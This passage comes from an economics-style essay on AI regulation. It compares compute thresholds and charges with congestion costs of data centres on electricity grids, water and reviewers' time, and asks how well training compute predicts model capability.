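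Uncertainty about the harm does not appear in the formula, because it makes a charge and a limit worse by the same amount. That changes if harm and value rise together, which seems likely for AI. A breakthrough could make computing both more profitable and more dangerous. Developers paying a fixed charge would then expand just when they should hold back, which is a reason to prefer a limit.

Weitzman also argues that charges gain an advantage when many independent firms take part, because those that can cut back most cheaply do so first. Limits, he adds, gain an advantage when continuous measurement is expensive but a pass-or-fail test is cheap. For example, an inspector can easily see whether a mine has installed the required equipment, but its leakage into nearby rivers is hard to measure. Similarly, checking whether one training run passed 10^26 FLOP may be cheaper than metering all of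 a company's computing.

Weitzman compares one fixed price with one fixed quantity because these are simple and common. He accepts that more elaborate rules could do better if they cost nothing to use. In the example with rising harm, a charge that rose by $2 million for each extra unit of total use would always equal the harm. Developers would then choose the right amount whatever computing was worth to them. To set this charge, the regulator would need to know how harm rises with use, but not what computing is worth to developers.

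### A charge that rises with reliance on AI

Meng (2026), in *Cognitive Debt*, proposes a charge of this kind for AI use. Cognitive debt is Meng's term for work people have produced with AI that they could not reproduce or check on their own. Society's "leverage" is its total cognitive debt divided by its total unaided skill. As leverage rises, so does the chance of a crisis in which AI fails many people at once:

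chance of a crisis = 1 − e^(−λ × M × Ω^γ)

Ω is leverage and M measures how concentrated the AI market is. The constant λ sets the level of risk, and γ sets how fast it rises. If λ × M is 0.1 and γ is 2 (invented values), raising leverage from 0.5 to 1 increases the chance of a crisis from 2.5 to 9.5 percent. A crisis also does more damage when leverage is high, because fewer people can find and correct the AI's mistakes. The expected loss therefore rises faster and faster near a danger point.

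Meng's tax covers three harms that a user of AI imposes on others. Using AI raises the risk of a crisis, reduces society's shared ability to check AI's work, and pressures competitors to use more AI to keep up. Like a congestion charge, the tax rises with society's leverage, not the individual's. It also rises in periods without crises, because people conclude that AI is safe and rely on it more.

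These results depend on strong assumptions:

- A person's output equals their skill multiplied by a boost from AI, so somebody with no skill gets nothing from it.
- AI becomes less effective in a crisis, and people with more cognitive debt lose more.
- People build skill only by working unaided or practising deliberately. Debt grows faster the more of their thinking they hand over, and it compounds like interest.
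- Debt compounds faster than skill fades, and people who use AI heavily do not learn enough to make up the difference.
- AI gets worse as people use it more, because developers train new models on AI output and fewer people catch errors.

Meng also assumes people judge the risk by how often crises have happened. Someone who understood the whole model would not become more confident just because nothing had gone wrong yet.

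The assumption that AI gets worse with use fits recent experience poorly, since AI systems have improved quickly while their use has spread. Meng's figures come from simulations with chosen values, not from estimates based on data, and Meng leaves open whether the effect is large. The model shows which conditions would justify a rising charge on AI use, but gives little evidence that they hold.

The proposed tax applies to AI that replaces a person's thinking, not to compute, and it exempts AI that works as a tutor. A student who asks for a finished essay may use the same number of operations as one who asks for criticism of a draft, so measuring compute could not separate the two uses.

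### Harm that depends on the size of one run

The harm from a training run may depend only on the size of that run, not on how much computing anyone else does. Suppose a dangerous model would cause $10 billion of damage, and the chance that a run produces one rises with the run's size to a maximum of 1 percent. The table compares a steep increase in that chance with a gradual one. All the figures are invented.

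| Training run (FLOP) | Expected harm, steep increase | Expected harm, gradual increase |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | $0.01m | $9m |
| 3 × 10^25 | $0.8m | $23m |
| 10^26 | $50m | $50m |
| 3 × 10^26 | $99m | $75m |
| 10^27 | $100m | $91m |

The ideal charge on each run equals its expected harm. If expected harm rises steeply, a rule that charges nothing up to 10^26 FLOP and $100 million above it comes within about $1 million of the ideal for every run in the table except the one at 10^26 FLOP. If expected harm rises gradually, the same rule undercharges a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP by $23 million and overcharges one of 3 × 10^26 FLOP by $25 million.

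The steep case also shows why a cut-off of this kind has to apply to each run. Ten runs of 10^25 FLOP would cause $0.1 million of expected harm in total, while a single run of 10^26 FLOP would cause $50 million with the same amount of computing. A flat charge per FLOP or a threshold on a company's total computing for the year would treat the ten smaller runs and the single large one alike.

A steep increase in harm justifies a cut-off only if the regulator knows roughly where it occurs. Suppose $100 million of expected harm appears abruptly somewhere between 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP, and the regulator spreads the odds evenly over that range on a logarithmic scale. It should then expect $24 million of harm from a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP, $50 million from one of 10^26 and $74 million from one of 3 × 10^26. These figures are almost the same as in the gradual column. If nobody can locate the jump,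 the regulator should therefore use a charge that rises gradually, unless it has some other reason for a cut-off.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) distinguishes step risk from state risk. Step risk comes with each gain in capability, however quickly a developer makes it. State risk builds up month by month while a model is in use, because the model has repeated chances to act against its developer's intentions or help somebody misuse it.

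Suppose a new model adds a one-time risk of 2 percent, plus 1 percent for every month before its successor arrives. The total is about 5 percent if the successor takes three months and about 8 percent if the developer slows down and takes six, unless it uses the extra time to make the model safer. An examination before each new model suits the one-time risk, while the monthly risk calls for a duty that continues as long as the model is in use. Gan measures capability directly, so applying this to compute would also require knowing how closely compute and capability are related.

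### The fixed cost of covering a developer

A cut-off can be right even when harm rises linearly with compute. Suppose examining a developer of any size costs $2 million and prevents $0.1 million of harm for every 10^24 FLOP the developer used in training.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Harm averted | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | $0.1m | $2m | −$1.9m |
| 10^25 | $1m | $2m | −$1m |
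| 2 × 10^25 | $2m | $2m | 0 |
| 3.6 × 10^25 (the invented developer) | $3.6m | $2m | $1.6m |
| 10^26 | $10m | $2m | $8m |

Examinations are worthwhile above 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is the fixed cost of an examination divided by the harm it averts per unit of compute. If examinations cost half as much, the threshold should fall to 10^25 FLOP. The calculation includes only the harm that an examination averts, so a developer should not have to pay for one that would change nothing, even if the model is dangerous.

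Different duties should have different thresholds. If a notification costs $10,000 and averts $5,000 of harm per 10^24 FLOP, it is worth requiring at 2 × 10^24 FLOP and above, a tenth of the threshold for an examination. The resulting schedule has two steps, even though harm rises steadily with compute.

AcaWiki's *Does Size Matter?*, a summary of a 2004 article by C. Stephen Bradford, gives the general argument for exempting small businesses. Rules with fixed costs give large firms a cost advantage that lasts even after firms have adjusted to the rule, while the benefit of regulating a firm grows with its size. Exempting small firms or giving them lighter duties is therefore efficient.

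Kaplow argues that this reasoning overlooks how firms change their output in response to the rule. Suppose a regulated firm makes ten units that each do $1 of harm. It then cuts production to four units to qualify for an exemption and stops taking precautions, so each unit does more harm. If each unit now does $2 of harm, the total falls from $10 to $8, but if each does $3, the total rises to $12. Firms that shrink to escape a rule can therefore make society better or worse off.

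Kaplow also proves that it can be best to exempt no firms, however expensive the rule is to follow. Exempt firms do not pay for the harm they do, and some may produce goods worth less than that harm. A costly rule would drive those firms out of business, and society would gain. Higher compliance costs do not always justify a larger exemption either. A firm that is just willing to shrink to qualify for the exemption saves the cost of complying but loses an equal amount of profit, so its shrinking affects society only through any change in harm.

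How much this matters for AI depends on how harmful the models from developers below the threshold are. If most of these models are useful and nearly harmless, driving their developers out would be a loss, and the simple calculation is a fair guide. The simple calculation makes the exemption too generous if many of the models do serious damage.

The cut-off could also emerge without the government choosing it, if the government charged each developer for the harm its models do. Suppose unexamined models do $0.3 million of harm per 10^24 FLOP and examined ones do $0.2 million. An examination then saves a developer $0.1 million per 10^24 FLOP. A developer with 10^25 FLOP would save $1 million, so it would not spend $2 million on an examination. The hypothetical developer, with 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, would save $3.6 million and would volunteer for one.

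The dividing line is again 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The government does not need to know what an examination costs, and a developer that could arrange one for $1 million would volunteer for it from 10^25 FLOP. Kaplow proves that this combination of two charges and voluntary regulation gives the best possible result in his model. The combination requires the government to know both rates of harm, and Kaplow points out that governments do not generally use such taxes.

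If the government can charge only firms above an exemption, the best charge is lower than the harm they do, because charging for the full harm would give too many of them a reason to shrink. This is relevant to New York and Illinois, whose laws collect payments only from large developers.

### Staged approval when developers are too optimistic

A charge for future harm affects a developer's plans only if the developer expects the harm. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) study a developer that is more optimistic than the rest of society about what its system will do. They compare taxes with a requirement to test the system and get approval.

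Suppose a developer would earn $50 million by releasing a system. Society expects the release to do $80 million of harm to others, but the developer expects only $30 million. If the government waits and charges for the actual harm, the developer expects to make $20 million after tax and releases the system, even though society expects a net loss of $30 million. This tax would work perfectly if the two had the same beliefs about the harm.

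A tax after the fact also fails when the harm is larger than the developer can pay. If a company worth $1 billion causes a $100 billion disaster, it can cover 1 percent of the damage, so it has little reason to worry about the rest. Guerreiro and colleagues model this by limiting the tax to the developer's sales revenue.

An upfront tax of $80 million would stop the release because it is based on society's estimate of the harm. The difficulty arises earlier, when the developer can test the system on a limited number of users. A trial shows how dangerous the system is but can also hurt people. An optimistic developer wants too large a trial because it underestimates the harm and expects good results.

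To correct this with a tax, the government would have to tax developers at a higher rate the more optimistic they are. But it cannot see what they believe, and they would save money by pretending to be worried. A single rate would not work either. Suppose the right trial has 1,000 users, and at some tax rate a cautious developer chooses 700 while an optimistic one chooses 3,000. Raising the rate would make the cautious developer's trial even less informative, and lowering it would make the optimistic developer's trial even more dangerous.

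Guerreiro and colleagues propose approval in two stages. The regulator first decides whether an AI system can be released immediately or needs a trial, and sets the maximum number of users in the trial. After seeing the results, it approves the system or orders the developer to withdraw it. In the example, a limit of 1,000 users leads both developers to run a trial of the right size, because without a tax each would want at least that many users. The limit also works when a developer could not pay for the harm, since it does not depend on charging the developer afterwards.

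They call their policy a "simple threshold rule" because the regulator intervenes only when uncertainty about the harm is high enough. The threshold applies to uncertainty rather than compute. Applying the rule would mean estimating that uncertainty for every new system, so a regulator might still use compute to decide which systems to look at first.

They argue against taxes that stay proportional to the number of users, but show that a tax with a sudden jump could achieve the same result as approval, for example by taking all the revenue of a developer that chose the wrong size of trial. Such a tax is effectively a penalty for breaking a limit. Even in the second stage, the best proportional tax is either zero or the system's full price, which amounts to permitting the system or banning it.

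Approval looks best in this model partly because Guerreiro and colleagues measure success by society's beliefs and assume that the regulator shares them. An overly pessimistic regulator would block useful systems, and one captured by large companies would let harmful ones through. Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge the risk of capture and the cost of compliance but model neither.

They also assume that the harm comes from people using the system and stops when the developer withdraws it. This reasonably describes a chatbot that gives bad advice. But a developer cannot withdraw a model after someone has stolen it or after publishing its parameters, and an agent can cause damage during development, before it has any users. For those dangers, the regulator would have to step in before the trial, and possibly before training.

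## Whether AI computing causes congestion

AI computing causes congestion only where it crowds a limited, shared resource. Of the eight kinds of harm that Faivre and Cen list as ones AI may impose on outsiders, its use of electricity and water fits this description best. Its demands on the limited time of people who check its work, such as reviewers and courts, also fit. Carbon emissions do not, since a tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same damage however much computing other companies do. Most of the other harms, such as discrimination and loss of privacy, do not fit either, since a lender's discriminatory software, for example, harms an applicant just as much if no other lender uses AI.

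Congestion does not affect the risk of catastrophic misuse or loss of control. A model that could help somebody build a biological weapon is equally dangerous however much spare capacity the power grid has.

### Electricity at the peak

A grid has to meet demand at every moment, so its peak load, the highest demand of the year, determines how many power stations and lines it needs. On a mild night, one more kilowatt-hour costs little more than the fuel. On a hot afternoon, the grid operator has to use its most expensive power stations and, if those are not enough, cut off some customers. Texas uses what economists call scarcity pricing, letting wholesale prices rise steeply in such hours, with offers capped at $5,000 per megawatt-hour. The high prices encourage customers to use less and investors to build more.

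Data centres add to peak electricity demand because they run almost constantly, but they could avoid much of this demand. The hypothetical developer keeps 51,000 chips busy serving customers. If each draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, they use about 71 megawatts. Switching off half of them during the year's 20 peak hours would halve the load in those hours and reduce the developer's computing for the year by about 0.1 percent. The amount it would pay under a charge per FLOP would also fall by only 0.1 percent, so the charge would give it almost no reason to do this.

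When a grid has spare capacity, new demand can lower other people's bills. Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $100 million a year, sells a billion kilowatt-hours and spends 5 cents on fuel for each, so the average price is 15 cents. A data centre that buys another 250 million kilowatt-hours from the existing power stations spreads the fixed costs over more sales, and the average falls to 13 cents. If the utility has to spend another $60 million a year on new power stations and lines to serve the data centre, the average rises to 17.8 cents.

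*Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (Watten, Bistline and Blanford, 2026) found that prices mostly fell in this way in the United States between 2015 and 2024. Residential prices dropped by about 0.4 percent for every 10 percent increase in data-centre capacity. A simple comparison of states could mislead, because developers may choose places where they expect power to stay cheap. Watten and colleagues therefore used only the data-centre growth they could predict from the length of interstate highway in a 1947 federal plan, which should not itself affect electricity prices once they account for each state's population and economy. The prediction is fairly weak, but a statistical test designed for weak predictions still ruled out a price increase. The researchers warn that limits on new supply could reverse the result.

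The country's largest grid has since run into such limits. PJM Interconnection, which serves more than 67 million people from New Jersey to Illinois, uses auctions to set what power stations are paid to be available in a future year. *An Investigation of PJM’s Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), written for New Jersey's utility regulator, reports that this price rose from $28.92 per megawatt-day for 2024/25 to $269.92 for 2025/26. It has stayed at $325 or more since, despite temporary caps. At $325, a household that draws 3 kilowatts at the peak would pay about $356 a year, up from about $32 in 2024/25, if its supplier passes on the full price.

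Data centres accounted for $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion in charges from the July 2026 auction, according to an estimate that PJM's independent market monitor gave Utility Dive. The monitor compares an auction's actual result with a calculation that leaves data centres out of the demand forecast. The difference shows what data centres added under current conditions, but those conditions include slow permitting and an equipment shortage, which Lahvis and colleagues also blame for the high prices. The same data centres would have cost other customers less if the grid could have been expanded faster.

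Much of this cost comes from data centres that companies have not built yet, and a charge per FLOP would collect nothing from them until they start computing. The monitor attributed $6.5 billion of the previous auction's cost to data centres, and Utility Dive reports that about $6.2 billion of that related to unbuilt ones.

Higher prices alone are not an externality that makes society poorer, because the owners of power stations gain what customers lose. Customers may still deserve protection, but the case for a congestion charge is stronger when the grid runs short of capacity. PJM's July 2026 auction left it 6,831 megawatts below its reliability requirement, which allows for one shortage in ten years (PJM, 2026). The previous auction fell short by a similar amount, which PJM's *2027/2028 BRA Reserve Target Shortfall Report* attributes to a surge in data-centre demand combined with supply-chain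 problems. Both times the price had reached its cap, so it could not rise further to hold back demand. When capacity is short, another large data centre increases everybody's risk of a blackout, and its owner bears only a small part of that risk.

*Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) models what would happen in Texas if companies built all 371 data centres they had announced there, with 38.9 gigawatts of demand by 2030. In the main case, which uses 2023 weather and assumes the grid can add power stations and lines, households pay 1.64 cents more per kilowatt-hour from May to October. About two-thirds of the increase comes from higher wholesale prices and the rest from new transmission.

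The wholesale part rises disproportionately when companies build the last quarter of the announced data-centre capacity. It is 0.67 cents if they build a quarter of that capacity, 0.71 cents for half, 0.76 cents for three-quarters, and 1.12 cents for all of it, so the last quarter adds about four times as much as the middle two together. Neither a flat charge per megawatt nor the smooth curve in the road-congestion formula would fit this pattern well.

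The location of added demand matters at least as much as its size. Zhou and colleagues tested adding 5 gigawatts of demand at different places without letting the grid expand. Near Houston, customers went without 34.5 gigawatt-hours over the season. At Childress, where the lines can bring in less power, the shortfall was more than 500 times as large. The effect on other customers therefore depends on how many megawatts are drawn at the peak, and where. FLOP would be a poor substitute for this measure, because the same operations can be run in either place and at any hour.

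### Size lines for large loads

A new grid connection can impose a large cost all at once. Suppose a substation has 60 megawatts of spare capacity. A bakery that needs half a megawatt can connect without an upgrade, but a 100-megawatt data centre requires a new line costing $150 million. The utility has to build that line even if the data centre then stands half empty. Engineers also have to study the connection in advance, and for a bakery the study would cost more than any problem it was likely to find. Both facts justify a threshold on capacity but not on kilowatt-hours, because the new line is needed for the size of the connection, not the energy used over time.

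A 2025 Texas law, Senate Bill 6, required the state's utility commission to write standards for new connections of 75 megawatts or more. *Texas Senate Bill 6 Update* (Boldt 2026) describes the draft of March 2026, which would have required a non-refundable fee of $50,000 per megawatt and a deposit of the same size before the study. A customer that cancelled or shrank its project would have lost about 80 percent of the deposit. A 75-megawatt data centre would have owed $3.75 million for each payment, while a 74-megawatt one would have owed neither. The hypothetical developer's 71 megawatts, if all on one site, would also have been exempt. Above the threshold, both payments would have grown in proportion to capacity, so the draft combined a notch with a linear charge.

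In September the commission dropped the non-refundable fee from the rule and gave data centres more time to reach the milestones for switching on (DiGangi, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*, 2026). A deposit addresses the problem of unbuilt data centres better than an electricity tax would, because the utility may have to start planning lines years before the customer uses any power.

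Texas also deals with congestion more directly. ERCOT, which runs the state's main grid, will tell large customers in its new study how much power they can always draw, and the most they can draw if they accept cuts when the grid is short or bring their own generators. A data centre that wants 200 megawatts might get 120 without conditions and the other 80 only if ERCOT may cut that portion. Unlike a threshold or a yearly charge, this targets the few hours when the grid is full. White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* adds that in an emergency, the cuts imposed on a data centre beside a power station can exceed the station's capacity.

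Large computing sites also create a risk during brief voltage disturbances, when many of them may disconnect at once. A commission adviser wrote that these reliability concerns grow with each large site that connects, according to E&E News' *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online*. For this risk, the megawatts that could disconnect at the same moment matter more than the sites' annual electricity use.

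Federal rules have no single threshold. In October 2025, the Energy Department proposed rules for connecting customers above 20 megawatts, according to POWER's *FERC Sets June Deadline to Rewrite Large-Load Grid Rules* (2026). The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission responded on 18 June 2026 by ordering six regional grid operators, not including ERCOT in Texas, to defend their rules for large customers or propose new ones. The commission let each operator decide what counts as a large customer.

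PJM uses a 50-megawatt threshold more narrowly, to limit when customers with their own generators can subtract that power from the demand on which they pay for transmission. National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load* (2026) notes an exemption for some factories that use their generators' steam. Mondaq's *FERC Directs PJM To Facilitate Faster Integration Of Large Electric Loads* describes another option for a data centre beside a power station. The data centre can contract for a fixed maximum number of megawatts from the grid and pay capacity charges on that maximum, so the charge is linear in reserved capacity rather than in use.

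The federal rules are still changing. In October, FERC rejected most of PJM's plan to cut power to large customers that had not matched their demand with new generation, saying the plan intruded on the states' powers and appeared discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). The grid operators filed new proposals on 16 November, and PJM now wants to study large customers and new power stations together in a one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

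All these thresholds are in megawatts, which measure strain on the grid better than FLOP/s do. The revoked executive order's threshold for clusters, 10^20 FLOP/s, corresponds to about 101,000 Nvidia H100 chips at peak speed, which would draw about 140 megawatts at 1.4 kilowatts each. With chips that perform twice as many operations per watt, a cluster at the same threshold would draw 70 megawatts.

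### Water

Water supplies also have local limits, which change with the season. Suppose a river basin can spare 20 million litres a day in February and 5 million in August. A data centre that evaporates 4 million litres a day causes no shortage in either month. Adding an identical data centre still causes no shortage in February, but leaves the basin 3 million litres a day short in August. Neither annual use nor the total for a state with several basins would reveal the problem.

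Water prices are a poor warning of shortages because utilities usually set them to recover the cost of pipes and treatment works. Faivre and Cen point out that data centres generally use the same drinking water as their neighbours and that charging for it could encourage them to use recycled water. Some communities have reported changes in water pressure that interrupted supply. These reports show that local shortages are possible, but they don't establish how common shortages are or how much AI contributes to them.

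A utility could measure a data centre's water use with an ordinary meter, but the harm from each litre depends on the state of the basin at the time. Estimating water use from FLOP would add another source of error, because water use also depends on the cooling system. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid, 2026) reports that cooling may consume a lot of water in some facilities, and describes methods ranging from air cooling to chilled water and liquid cooling. A charge should therefore be per litre of drinking water, with a higher rate in dry basins and dry months. If a basin is close to running out, a limit on withdrawals would be safer than a charge.

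### Carbon emissions

Carbon emissions are the clearest case for a flat rate. Carbon dioxide spreads through the whole atmosphere, and one company's emissions are tiny compared with the total. Its second tonne therefore does almost exactly as much damage as its first, even though the damage from warming as a whole may accelerate. Doubling the computing at a data centre also roughly doubles its emissions, as long as the same kind of power station supplies the extra electricity.

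Carbon emissions per FLOP still vary. Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid estimate that gas power emits 885 pounds of carbon dioxide equivalent per megawatt-hour and coal power 2,089 pounds, including methane's effects over 100 years. At 71 megawatts, the hypothetical developer uses about 7,800 megawatt-hours for every 10^25 FLOP of inference. That produces about 3,100 tonnes if gas supplies the power and 7,400 tonnes if coal does, but the developer would pay the same in both cases under a single rate per FLOP.

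A government that charges data centres for emissions also has to choose which emission factor to use. The average factor divides a grid's total emissions by its total output, while the marginal factor measures how much emissions rise when demand does. Suppose solar panels supply half of a grid's electricity and gas the rest, so the average is about 440 pounds per megawatt-hour. If the solar panels are already producing all they can, a new data centre makes the gas plants burn more, adding 885 pounds per megawatt-hour. A charge based on the average would be half what it should be. Bolaños-Zuñiga and Lamadrid favour marginal factors for this reason, but these vary by hour and location and are harder to determine than electricity use, which a meter records.

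Relieving the grid can increase emissions, because a data centre that has to stop drawing power during an emergency may switch to diesel generators. These produce about twice as much greenhouse gas per megawatt-hour as gas power stations and, without pollution controls, about 45 times as much nitrogen oxide, which harms people nearby. This local pollution depends on where and when the generators run, so it needs a separate charge or limit.

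### The time of human reviewers

AI can produce a court filing or a report of a software flaw in seconds, but a person may need an hour to check whether it is right. Faivre and Cen count this burden among the harms of misinformation and say it falls on users, platforms and public institutions. They add that such harms are diffuse and hard to trace to particular outputs. No one could calculate from a company's total FLOP how many hours of checking its AI had caused.

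The delay rises steeply as reviewers approach their limit. Suppose a team that maintains free software can check 100 reports a week on average. If reports arrive at random and some take much longer than others, a standard queueing formula gives

average time to an answer = 1 ÷ (reports the team can check per week − reports arriving per week)

The table converts the results into working days. Its last column shows the total delay that one more report imposes on all the others.

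| Reports per week | Average time to an answer | Delay imposed on others |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1 days | 0.1 days |
| 90 | 0.5 days | 4.5 days |
| 99 | 5 days | 495 days |
| 110 | Keeps growing, as the backlog rises by 10 a week | No stable figure |

A false report takes up an hour of an engineer's time whether a large model or a small one wrote it. If the hypothetical developer's model generated 2,000 tokens for the report, a charge of $1 million per 10^25 FLOP would add about a sixtieth of a cent. The engineer's hour costs hundreds of thousands of times more. A charge per FLOP might even do harm, because it would be higher for a model that uses more computing to check its own work, and such a model could waste less of the engineer's time. The charge should be per submission, perhaps with a small deposit that the team returns if the report is honest. The team can also handle more reports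 by using AI to sort them.

Grid engineers in Texas have faced a similar problem, caused by AI companies' demand for power rather than by AI-written text. Large customers have to wait in an interconnection queue while engineers study whether the grid can serve them. The queue grew from 56 gigawatts to 205 gigawatts in the year to October 2025, according to *How New Law Transforms Large-Load Power Projects in Texas* (Brown, Gerbas and Irvin, 2025). By June 2026 it had passed 438 gigawatts, nearly 89 percent of it from data centres, and Mondaq's *PUCT Approves “Batch Zero” Framework* (2026) describes a growing backlog and repeated restudies under the old system of studying projects one by one. These figures measure the power requested, not the number of studies, so the engineers' workload may have grown more slowly than the queue.

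The requests add up to more than five times the highest demand ERCOT has ever recorded, and The Energy Mag's *Texas Regulators Approve ERCOT Batch Process for AI Data Center Power Requests* (2026) notes that much of this capacity is unlikely to be built. Every speculative project takes engineers' time away from real ones. ERCOT now plans to study qualifying projects together and announce the first allocations in April 2027. To receive an allocation, a customer has to show that it controls its site, post financial security and sign a notarised statement. These conditions screen applications before engineers study them, and none requires measuring how much computing the data centre would do.

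### Too many reports for a regulator

A regulator that requires reports from AI developers has the same problem. Suppose developers have 20,000 incidents a year, 20 of them serious, and a state office can read 1,000 reports closely. If only the largest developers report, the office might receive 400 reports, including 12 of the serious ones, and read them all. If everybody reports, it receives all 20 serious ones but can read only one report in twenty, so if it chose at random it would find one serious report on average. Requiring everybody to report helps only if the office can sort the reports well enough to find more than 12 serious ones.

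Every extra report delays or hides others, which is a reason for a threshold even if small developers' incidents are as serious as large developers'. This argument applies to written reports that somebody has to interpret. If every developer also sent a yearly figure for its computing, a database could store 20,000 of them and flag the unusual ones at little cost. A regulator could therefore collect figures from every developer and ask far fewer for written reports.

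Charging for each report would reduce the number of reports but would also discourage developers from reporting serious incidents. A severity threshold is better because it removes minor reports while keeping the important ones, whatever the size of the model. However, assessing severity takes more judgement than measuring FLOP, and a developer may describe a serious incident as minor.

A regulator can receive a large volume of paper without reaching its limit. POWER reports that FERC received more than 3,500 pages of comments on the Energy Department's proposal. At two minutes a page, one person could read them in about three working weeks, although answering them would take longer. The American state laws require reports only of critical safety incidents, and only from the few developers above their compute threshold. The states could probably extend that duty to many more developers before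 they had too few staff to read the reports, provided they still required reports only of critical incidents.

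## How well training compute predicts capability and harm

Data that OpenAI and Anthropic published in November and December 2026 make it easier to check how well training compute predicts capability. The evidence linking capability to harm is more limited and consists mostly of incidents at a few companies that rarely publish compute figures.

### What scaling laws forecast

Scaling laws forecast a model's loss. A common form is

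loss = floor + k × (training compute)^(−a)

The floor is the error that no model can remove, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. Researchers estimate k and a from small training runs and use them to forecast the loss of a large one. If a is 0.1 (an invented value), using ten times the compute removes about a fifth of the loss above the floor.

These constants describe one developer's methods, and better data or a better model design produces a different curve. Forecasts along one curve can be accurate, but comparing FLOP figures from two companies, or from one company two years apart, is a poor way to tell which model is better.

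Loss helps forecast how capable a model will be right after pre-training, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer. But it does not reflect reinforcement learning, which comes later and can add a great deal of capability. The table compares loss with capability for four OpenAI models, using Kaplan's figures as reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one number.

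| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but scores 12 points below o3. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet have almost the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140.

Training compute could have been a better predictor than loss here, because the EU and the American states count the compute used for reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning added little to the count at the time. Epoch AI, a research group, reports that post-training was a small part of total training compute, and that GPT-5 became the leading model in August 2025 with less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI expected later GPT models to use more compute again.

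Some of the gain also comes from running a model for longer. The best reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, gained about 13 points on Epoch AI's index in the eleven months from o1-mini to GPT-5, while models without reasoning gained about 6 points a year. Reasoning models have had both extra reinforcement learning and more tokens per answer, and the scores do not separate the two effects. Legally, however, only the reinforcement learning counts as training. If the hypothetical developer's model writes 50,000 tokens of reasoning instead of a 500-token answer, it performs 4 × 10^16 operations instead of 4 × 10^14, but its training compute is still 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

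### The evidence that pre-training still matters

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's loss figures on 22 November and argued that they track something important. He reports that OpenAI's models began producing groundbreaking mathematics once loss fell to about 0.76. He expects more new abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know which ones.

In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi finds little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, so he attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress over that time to later training and reasoning. Loss then fell sharply between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. He doubts this proves that lower loss caused the mathematical results, because everything else about the models was improving too. The researcher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the loss curve may partly be a measurement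 artefact, and OpenAI acknowledges that it tested on a small amount of text.

A steady improvement can produce a sudden ability when a task has many steps. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90 percent of the time finishes the task about once in 200 attempts, while one that gets each step right 99 percent of the time finishes it in 60 percent of attempts. A scaling law might forecast the improvement per step quite well, but it would not show which tasks have 50 steps or how reliable a model has to be before the result is dangerous.

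A regulator could use loss as the trigger instead of compute. One METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, thinks loss would be a better guide because much of the recent acceleration comes from getting more out of each FLOP. Loss does fall as developers become more efficient, but it misses reinforcement learning, as the table shows. Loss figures are also not directly comparable between companies that divide text into tokens differently. Microsoft could compare its MAI-2 Base model with OpenAI's models only because it used the same tokenizer and had permission to use OpenAI's test text.

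### How fast the compute needed for a capability falls

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, used more than 200 evaluations of models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate how quickly training becomes more efficient. They found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance at predicting text halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. The effect on a fixed line is

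compute needed after t months = original compute × 2^(−t/h)

where h is the halving time. The Biden administration chose 10^26 FLOP in October 2023, 37 months before December 2026. If the eight-month rate continued, a developer could now match a 10^26 model of that time with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. At the ends of the range, the figure is 6 × 10^23 or 1.6 × 10^25. The estimate does not include the later gains from reasoning, so it may understate how much less compute a developer needs today. It also extends a trend several years past its data.

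Researchers disagree about what such estimates measure. In the forum exchange *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, one participant argues that the language model Gopher may have beaten its peers because Google had 20 times as many books to train it on, rather than because of a better algorithm. Either explanation weakens the link between FLOP and capability, but which one is right affects how fast a capability spreads, since a small developer can copy a published algorithm more easily than it can acquire millions of scanned books.

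Training efficiency may also be improving faster than before. METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic redacted the details of what was driving the speedup, so outsiders cannot tell how much of it comes from more efficient training. If the halving time had dropped from eight months to four, the compute needed for a given capability would fall eightfold in a year instead of nearly threefold.

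Developers behind the frontier also save compute by learning from those ahead, for example through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow closely. Distillation accounts for only part of that difference, which also includes the benefit of published ideas and stolen secrets. Because the EU does not count the compute used to train the stronger model, a distilled model can be well below the threshold even when the stronger model is above it.

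### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

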